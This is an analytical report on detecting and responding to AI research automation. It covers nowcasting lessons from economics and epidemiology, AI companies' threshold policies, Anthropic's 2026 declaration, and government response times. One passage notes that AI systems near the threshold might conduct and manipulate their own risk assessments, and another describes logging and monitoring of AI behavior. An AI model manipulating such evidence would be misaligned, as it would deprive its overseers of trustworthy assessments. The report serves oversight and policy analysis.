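Later revisions can make an indicator look better than it was. Agencies correct their first estimates as fuller data come in, so a test on corrected figures uses information that nobody had at the time. Publishers of an index may also replace components that performed badly, which improves its apparent record in past recessions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim report that Diebold and Rudebusch showed in 1991 that the US leading index seemed to predict industrial production on revised data, but not on the data available at the time. Later tests found that the index did help in real time, but every forecasting method still performed considerably better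 on revised data.

This problem affects the Sahm rule less. According to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the government revises unemployment rates only once a year, to update the seasonal adjustment. Even so, the rule generally triggers a few months later on the original figures than on the revised ones, a large difference for an indicator whose main advantage is speed.

AI measurements are also revised after publication. METR's time horizon estimates changed when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, so a test of whether they would have warned of Anthropic's acceleration should use the figures METR had published at the time of the acceleration.

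### Counting cases before the reports arrive

Epidemiologists often face a more regular delay. Someone falls ill on Monday, sees a doctor on Tuesday and appears in the health agency's data on Thursday. The counts for the latest days are therefore too low, and an epidemic can seem to be shrinking while it is growing.

To correct for this, epidemiologists arrange the data in a *reporting triangle*. Each row is a day on which people fell ill, and each column is the number of days before the agency received their reports. In this invented example, today is Friday:

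| Fell ill | Same day | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 22 | 22 | 33 | 22 | – | 99 | 90% | 110 |
| Wednesday | 24 | 24 | 36 | – | – | 84 | 70% | 120 |
| Thursday | 30 | 30 | – | – | – | 60 | 40% | 150 |
| Friday | 33 | – | – | – | – | 33 | 20% | 165 |

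Earlier weeks, for which all the reports are in, show what share of cases usually arrives within each delay. The estimate is then

*estimated total = cases reported so far ÷ share usually reported by now.*

For Thursday, this gives 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. The raw counts fall from 100 to 33 over the week, while estimated new cases rise from 100 to 165.

Chance makes these estimates uncertain. If each of Thursday's cases independently had a 40% chance of being reported by Friday, the standard error for Thursday is √(60 × 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 15, so the true total probably lies between about 120 and 180. Friday's estimate depends on fewer reports and has a standard error of about 26.

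A change in the reporting delay can cause a larger error. If laboratories are so busy that the 60 reports received are only 30% of Thursday's cases, the true total is 200. The count of 60 alone doesn't reveal whether the delay has changed, and laboratories are most likely to fall behind during a surge.

### Sewage and search queries

Another approach is to find data that avoid the reporting delay. People infected with the coronavirus shed it in their stool whether or not they take a test. Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, measured the virus's genetic material in sewage sludge from the New Haven area of Connecticut in the spring of 2020. The lead they found depended on what they compared it with:

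| Compared with | Lead of the sewage measurements |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by the date of the report | 6–8 days |
| Hospital admissions | 1–4 days |
| Positive tests, by the date of the sample | 0–2 days |

Most of the sewage data's lead over reported cases thus came from delays in reporting test results. Faster reporting would have given officials much of the same warning without any sewage sampling. In the Heron example, too, sending usage figures straight to the regulator lengthened the warning from two months to seven without any new kind of measurement.

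Google Flu Trends is a well-known failure of the same general approach. From 2008, Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness, a week or two ahead of the official figures. It matched past seasons well but missed the 2009 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its later estimates exceeded the official figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 the estimate was more than twice the official figure. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

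Google chose the search terms for its flu estimates from about 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some matched by coincidence, such as searches about high school basketball, which also peak in winter. Google's engineers had to remove such terms by hand. Google also kept changing its search engine, and features such as suggested searches changed what people looked up. Official figures three weeks old estimated current flu levels better than Google's system did, but combining the two worked better than using either alone.

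Usage data from AI companies have the same weakness, because a company can change the tool that produces the data. A new version of a coding agent might save its work in smaller steps, which would raise the number of code changes without any increase in research. A regulator that tracks such counts monthly should regularly compare them with slower evidence, such as an outside evaluator's assessment, and adjust the counts when the two diverge.

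### What these methods could do for AI

Some AI measures, such as Epoch AI's and Anthropic's capability indices, are already composites. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading their 14 metrics together because each can make up for weaknesses in the others, but do not combine them into one number.

An index like the economists' would add up changes in different kinds of evidence. The illustration below uses invented monthly figures for Heron's developer. Each score is this month's change minus the usual change, divided by the typical deviation.

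| Measure | Usual change | Typical deviation | This month's change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance (index points) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| AI agents' share of research computing (percentage points) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of staff time spent directing and checking AI (percentage points) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The average score is 1.7. If the three measures varied independently, their average would typically deviate from zero by 1 ÷ √3, or 0.58, and this month's average would be 2.9 times that. But a new model would probably move all three at once. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the typical deviation would be 0.82, and this month's average would be only about twice that.

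Test scores can rise months before staff start using a model, whereas computing and staff time change as use changes. Averaging all three would therefore weaken the earliest signal. A regulator would do better to track test scores separately as a leading index and use the other two measures to check whether automation is following.

Unreleased models resemble unreported cases. Suppose developers usually release half of their new models within three months of first using them internally, and outsiders have seen three of the models that entered internal use three months ago. The estimated total is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, so three are probably still unreleased. Because the numbers are so small, the standard error is √(3 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 models, or 41% of the estimate, compared with 10% for Thursday's flu cases.

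A regulator would care more about the capabilities of the hidden models than their number. It could estimate their capabilities by extending the public trend over the usual gap between internal use and release. At the current pace, the estimated time horizon of the best internal model in November would be about 33 hours if the gap was one month and about 86 hours if it was six.

Neither calculation works for models that developers never release, just as a reporting triangle cannot count patients who never see a doctor. Suppose 12 models had entered internal use three months ago, and developers had released three and kept the other nine for research. Outsiders would again see three models and estimate six. The regulator could avoid the estimate if companies had to notify it confidentially on the day internal use began.

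AI data also have a ragged edge. Scores for public models arrive in bursts when companies release the models, staff surveys come a few times a year, and a company could report its computing use every month. A nowcast could use the monthly figures to update an estimate of the pace of progress between releases. It would need weights, which economists get from decades of past data.

### One case to calibrate on

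Economists choose the components and thresholds of an indicator by comparing them with past recessions, and even they have few to work with. The Sahm rule caught nine recessions out of nine. If it had the same independent chance of catching each one, the lowest chance consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

*0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.72.*

A rule that misses more than one recession in four could have matched the Sahm rule's perfect record by luck. For a rule with one success in one attempt, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 5% on the success rate. The evidence for the Sahm rule is weaker than a perfect record on unseen recessions would be, because Sahm knew about most of the recessions when she chose the threshold. The Congressional Research Service stresses that no theory explains why the rule should work, and that it rests only on a pattern in a small sample.

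Evaluators attribute at most one measured acceleration in AI research mainly to automation, the one at Anthropic, and they still dispute how much of it AI caused. OpenAI's progress also sped up from 2024, but nobody credited AI agents with that, so it could help test an index for false alarms. An index that would also have signaled automation at OpenAI in 2024 is probably detecting faster progress of any kind.

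Correcting for delays requires less historical data than learning to give early warnings. Epidemiologists can calibrate a reporting triangle within a single outbreak because they observe reporting delays every day. Regulators could likewise learn the usual gap between internal use and release from earlier models, if companies disclosed the dates. But they would need data from several accelerations in AI research to learn how many months beforehand test scores rise. Flu returns every winter, so researchers could find out within a few years that Google's estimates were wrong, but a regulator may not get a second chance to correct a trigger for AI research.

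Past data may also be a poor guide to the final stage of automation, when small changes in the metrics can mean large changes in research speed. An index calibrated on the earlier, gradual stages would give those small changes too little weight.

Economic statistics also average over many people. The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, so no single household can move it much. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so one company's decision to delay a release could dominate an industry index for months. Companies may also define research tasks or AI's contribution differently, in which case adding up their figures would be misleading.

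Those companies also have a stake in the answer. A household has little to gain by misreporting whether someone has a job, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company raising money may prefer to overstate it. Outside organizations could reduce both problems by collecting the data themselves under a standard procedure.

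Regulators could also start an archive like the one that let Sahm test the rule fairly. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis stores economic figures as agencies first published them, alongside later revisions. A regulator could do the same with companies' reports on test scores, computing and staff time, and record what each indicator implied when the figures arrived. Within a year or two, it would know how much companies revise their figures and how long their reports take, even if it still had only one acceleration to study.

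## How company safety policies define and declare a crossing

A measurement of AI progress triggers no action until someone decides that it meets a threshold. For research automation, executives at AI companies make that decision under voluntary policies that their companies wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic went through the whole process in 2026, from drafting a threshold to declaring it met.

### What counts as a crossing

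Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

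Anthropic defines a doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years used to. In its example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its help, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and either a "leading indicator" or a "lagging indicator" is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took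 in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one level when developers have used it to speed up their work and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

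| Company | Condition | Kind of milestone | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace the whole research staff | Capability | Security projects, logging, alignment checks and outside review |
| Anthropic | Progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly through automation | Effect, observed or forecast | The same |
| OpenAI (High) | AI is worth a skilled assistant for every researcher | Capability, judged by its value to staff | Tighter security |
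| OpenAI (Critical) | AI is a superhuman research scientist | Capability | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Model generations take a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Effect | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster | Effect | Tighter security |
| Google DeepMind | AI can automate any AI research team | Capability | Still tighter security |

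None of these conditions is purely a deployment milestone, so Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its research was evidence about the threshold but could not meet it. The policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but it concerns the risk of sabotage. Anthropic's regular risk reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

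### Late alarms

Both of OpenAI's Critical indicators come late. If OpenAI takes "several months" to mean three, then at five times the 2024 pace, 15 months' worth of progress occurs before the lagging indicator is met. If it then takes five months, as in the Heron example, for the company to declare the crossing and a regulator to learn of it, the total is eight months, or 40 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

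The leading indicator is early only relative to the measured speed-up. It would give a regulator little time to prepare for full automation, because a superhuman research scientist would already have the abilities that full automation requires.

In OpenAI's defense, the High level should come much sooner than Critical, and a company would reasonably want strong evidence before halting development, which is the response to a Critical finding. Anthropic's response is milder, and its threshold is lower, at twice the normal pace compared with OpenAI's five times. But an observed doubling can still take most of a year to confirm. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 of its policy has none for research automation.

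### Self-certification

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision on each risk report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway.

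The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies judge both conditions. Wrongly judging a model to be under the threshold is therefore less likely to get an outside check than wrongly judging it to be over, although it is the more dangerous mistake. Since April, the trust has been able to ask for a review in other cases. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report and should at least do so next time.

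At least 200 Anthropic employees see each report without redactions, and staff can report policy violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic warns that AI systems at this threshold might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. Its August risk report already included Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment.

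Companies can defend self-certification by saying that they have the data and know their models best. But Anthropic writes that third parties, probably under national regulation, should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until that happens, it declines to bind itself to its full recommendations for the industry, because if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

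### Three wordings in five months

In 2025, Anthropic had two research thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but added that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

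Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the entire policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that capability levels fixed in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, and this uncertainty weakened the case for action by other companies or governments. Slow studies added to the uncertainty. In biology, more powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials ended.

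The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the new threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

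The two readings of the threshold led to very different conclusions at the time. Anthropic's staff had just reported a median fourfold productivity gain in March. By their own account, they had already well exceeded the threshold if it meant doubling productivity, but they were far short of it if it meant doubling the pace, which Anthropic estimated that month would take about ten times the reported gain.

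In July, Anthropic also decided, in version 3.4, that AI would not cross the threshold by doubling the pace of progress if it were merely offsetting a slowdown. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would slow from 15 points a year to 8 on some index, and AI keeps it at 16. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is hardly faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because AI's contribution might only keep offsetting the slowdown. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

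This choice makes the threshold easier to check, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. It also means Anthropic could hand nearly all its research to AI without crossing the second part of the threshold, as long as overall progress stayed steady. A regulator worried about the loss of human oversight would need a different trigger.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the February rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic also publishes every version with a log of changes, so outsiders can see when a threshold moves. But a company that can reword a threshold as it gets close to crossing it has not really fixed a condition in advance. Between February and August, while Anthropic was revising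 this threshold, the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%.

### The risk reports of February and August

Anthropic's February risk report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR accepted this rating partly because of later evidence, and would probably have rejected it based on the original report alone. METR criticized the weaknesses of the staff survey, and also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of this kind of acceleration.

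By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a new report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also covered Model 2, an unreleased system that appeared to be stronger than Anthropic's best public model. The company had no plans to release it but was not slowing development broadly.

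In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up of its research as less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

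Anthropic's wording was accurate, but a reader of the public report could not tell whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97. A regulator might reasonably have waited for the next report if it was 1.3, but would have wanted to see the data immediately if it was 1.97.

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of its researchers leaned toward thinking they had not. METR had read the private report and seen a great deal of internal data, but it still couldn't settle the question more than three months after 15 July.

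### The declaration

Anthropic next discussed the threshold in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed the first on 26 October. Mowshowitz read it closely and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He took it to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone.

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. The amendment added text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), including a statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra quoted the statement four days later, by which time METR had published its assessment. Cotra compared the assessment with the text of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

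In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also admitted in its filings that it had identified past acceleration only afterward. So a company with full access to its own data can miss a speed-up while it is happening, and a regulator would be even more likely to miss it.

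If the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it. That is twice the determination lag in the Heron example and longer than time horizons take to double at the current pace. If the crossing came later, the lag was shorter, but no public evidence establishes the date.

Disclosure, however, was quick. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next was due by mid-February. The filing made the decision public up to three months sooner than the report would have. Companies that aren't selling shares wouldn't have this reason to announce a crossing early.

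The sale also gave Anthropic a large financial interest in how it described the threshold. A week after the declaration, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected share price of $70 to $78, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs. Some investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, while others might worry about regulation or a pause. It is therefore unclear whether the sale encouraged or discouraged declaring a crossing, though the legal penalties for misleading investors were a reason to disclose one.

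### What "observe or expect" changes

If a company has to observe a doubling, it can only declare the crossing after the change has happened. In the Heron example, the regulator hears of February's doubling 11 months late, and six of those months are measurement lag.

Suppose the policy also lets the company act on forecasts, and the company correctly predicts the doubling six months ahead. This removes the measurement lag. The company declares the threshold met in October, and the regulator learns of it in January, one month before the doubling. If the company announced its decision immediately, the regulator would have four months' notice.

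These gains depend on a forecast that outsiders usually cannot check. Anthropic showed METR forecasts for a future model but redacted most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz therefore wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Such forecasts can also be badly wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of the speed-up were far too low.

Anthropic's policy also doesn't define "expect". It sets no minimum probability and no time limit. Almost any company whose progress is accelerating could expect a doubling eventually, while a cautious reader might not expect one until the next model was nearly finished.

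The August report illustrates the problem. The policy already included the phrase "observe or expect", and Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. With stronger models on the way, it is hard to see why the company did not expect to reach 2. It could answer that it thought the estimate was too high, or that the speed-up might be temporary. But if the policy had required a declaration once a doubling within six months was more likely than not, Anthropic would have had to publish a clear answer in August.

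In practice, the clause gave little or no early warning, because Anthropic made its forecast-based declaration five days after METR published evidence that the doubling had probably already happened.

### A "cannot rule out" rule

A policy could instead require a company to act unless it can show that it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy used to do roughly this. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt counted in favor of stronger safeguards.

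METR's figures from Anthropic's capability index, a central estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, show how much the burden of proof matters. The threshold in each row is a factor of 2:

| Rule | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a crossing | The low end of the range is at least 2 | No |
| Best estimate | The central estimate is at least 2 | No, but only just |
| Forecast | The company expects the factor to reach 2 | Depends on the company's forecast |
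| Cannot rule out | The high end of the range is at least 2 | Yes |

The last rule would have triggered a response without a dispute over whether the factor was 1.97 or 2. It also gives a company a reason to collect better evidence, whereas under a rule that requires proof of a crossing, a company that measures badly can go longer without triggering a response.

But a "cannot rule out" rule can be triggered constantly when the measure takes months to detect a change. In the earlier example, analysts needed five releases over eight months to confirm that the speed of progress had doubled. They would need just as many to rule out a doubling, so the company could never exclude one within the past few months, and the rule would always be triggered.

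Saturated tests can't rule out a crossing either. In February, Anthropic treated this doubt as a reason for extra work. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the research threshold. A company can write a report whenever it is unsure about a crossing, but it could hardly stop development that often.

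### What followed

The threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems
- test Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining its internal workings
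- make its own search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its public bounty program
- report on all this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Some of this work had started long before the declaration. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, for example.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further, but it does not promise to meet them unilaterally. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. The developer should also show that malicious insiders could not use or steal the models for this purpose, and Anthropic includes a company's chief executive among the people whose access needs limits.

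Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies when Anthropic has a model over the threshold, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models were managing the risk well, and Anthropic had not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race in which some companies are less careful.

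Anthropic's basis for declaring the threshold met may affect whether outside review is required. Anthropic must have a heavily redacted report reviewed externally if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But it made the declaration because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether any current model counts. If one does, Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board, and will ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The public could then read an independent assessment about five weeks after the board received the report.

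On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which went further than the policy's list of safeguards required. When Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing a month earlier, he had not expected the company to take such a step alone.

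Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). They estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. A likely reason is that researchers can keep finding improvements while they wait and then use them in the delayed model. Other developers can also continue as before. The delay may still be useful for security work, but it gives governments almost no extra time.

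Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This could affect warning time more directly. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so if it gets access on the first day, it might finish before Anthropic starts using the model to develop its successor.

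## How long governments take to respond

Anthropic's chief executive could delay a training run by deciding to, but a government usually needs a legal basis first, and creating one is slow. In the Heron example, the regulator needs seven months to bring in an emergency rule, or four if it has already drafted one. Both figures are optimistic for new legislation. Even with a head start, the quickest of the AI laws passed by the EU, California and New York took almost a year to get from a bill to a law in force.

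### From noticing to enforcing

A report that a company has crossed a threshold has no effect until an official understands what it means. The government then has to decide to act, draft a measure, adopt it and give companies time to comply:

*response time = noticing + deciding + drafting + adopting + phasing in.*

If a company ignores the measure, enforcement takes more time. Governments often leave no public record of when they noticed a problem or decided to act, so timelines that start with a published bill make them look faster than they are. The European Commission, for example, published a policy paper on regulating AI in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the AI Act.

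| Step | EU AI Act | California | New York's RAISE Act | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill or proposal | April 2021 | SB 1047 in February 2024, SB 53 in January 2025 | March 2025 | None yet |
| Adoption | May 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed in September 2024, SB 53 signed in September 2025 | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 | – |
| In force | August 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 | – |

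The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law in force, and phasing it in will take another 48. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the dates. Bans on some uses of AI applied from February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, applied from August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

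One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

The EU passed the postponement itself much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council had given final approval by 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). So the EU can change a law in about seven months, at least when a deadline is close and the change mostly gives companies more time.

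In California, a veto delayed legislation on the largest AI models by a year. SB 1047 would have required developers of these models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced a narrower one, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 took effect just under 12 months after it was introduced, but it built on a debate that had started almost a year before its introduction. California's legislature finishes most of its work by mid-September, and new laws normally start in January, so legislators may not be able to act on a warning that arrives in October until the next year's session.

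New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act within three months, in June 2025. The governor signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that the legislature then had to pass separately. Companies got until January 2027 to prepare.

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not published a bill or a timetable for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles first, and hopes the G20 will do so at its summit in November 2027. If AI time horizons keep growing at their current pace, they will be about ten times as long by then. The government has delayed despite recognising the risk. On 30 November, Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself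 without human direction (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He also accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

Even when a law exists, a US federal agency may have to write detailed rules under it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules for a 2009 report, *Federal Rulemaking*. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The required steps alone can take 300 days: up to 90 for the White House to review a draft, often 60 for public comment, up to 90 for the White House to review the final version, and normally at least 60 between publication and the date a major rule takes effect. That total doesn't include the time needed to write or revise the rule.

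### Laws compared with AI development

The 39 months from the EU's proposal to its entry into force can be converted into doublings of the time horizon at the current pace:

*39.3 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling ≈ 10.9 doublings.*

While the EU was legislating, time horizons doubled about every seven months, which makes 5.6 doublings, or about a 50-fold increase. A legislature that took as long today would face about eleven doublings, or about a 2,000-fold increase.

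| Process | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doublings at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| California, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 taking effect | 23 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| Average US federal rule in the 2009 study | 48 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
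| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 17.6 | 9.1 |

New models also come out several times during a typical legislative process. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 84 days later. A company that released a model every 84 days would release four while a bill like SB 53 became law, and 14 in the time the EU took.

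How much this matters depends on the law. A duty to report serious incidents can apply to a model of any strength, so it doesn't become outdated when horizons double. A rule for models with a 40-hour horizon might cover no models when it is drafted and all the leading ones by the time it takes effect. Most triggers for research automation depend on capability in this way.

In the Heron example, the regulator learns of the capability milestone in October, four months before the pace of progress doubles. If the legislature introduced a bill that month and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect the following October, eight months after the doubling.

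### What governments can do in days

Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

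The department could act this quickly because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an existing regulation on exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

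The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period of a normal rule. Other agencies didn't review the order, and the official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee that they didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

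The department's authority to impose the controls is doubtful. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

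In November, the department used the same act for a broader measure, a rule that restricts the use of advanced chips in data centers serving Chinese companies. It filed the rule on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But those three days cover only the last step. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the rule "long-awaited".

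Other tools are also quick, but each has a limited effect on research inside a company:

| Tool | Time needed | Legal authority needed beforehand | Limits for research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order to one company | 3 days after release for Fable 5 | Export control law and regulations | American staff and their AI agents can keep working |
| Export rule for chips | 3 days from filing to effect in November, after long preparation | The same | Affects access to chips, but not what US companies do with theirs |
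| Subpoena | Days to issue, often weeks or months for a full answer | A law that gives the agency investigative powers | Produces information but doesn't restrict research |
| Procurement rule or contract term | Days to months | Procurement law | Affects only companies that want government business |
| Informal request | Days | None | The company can refuse |

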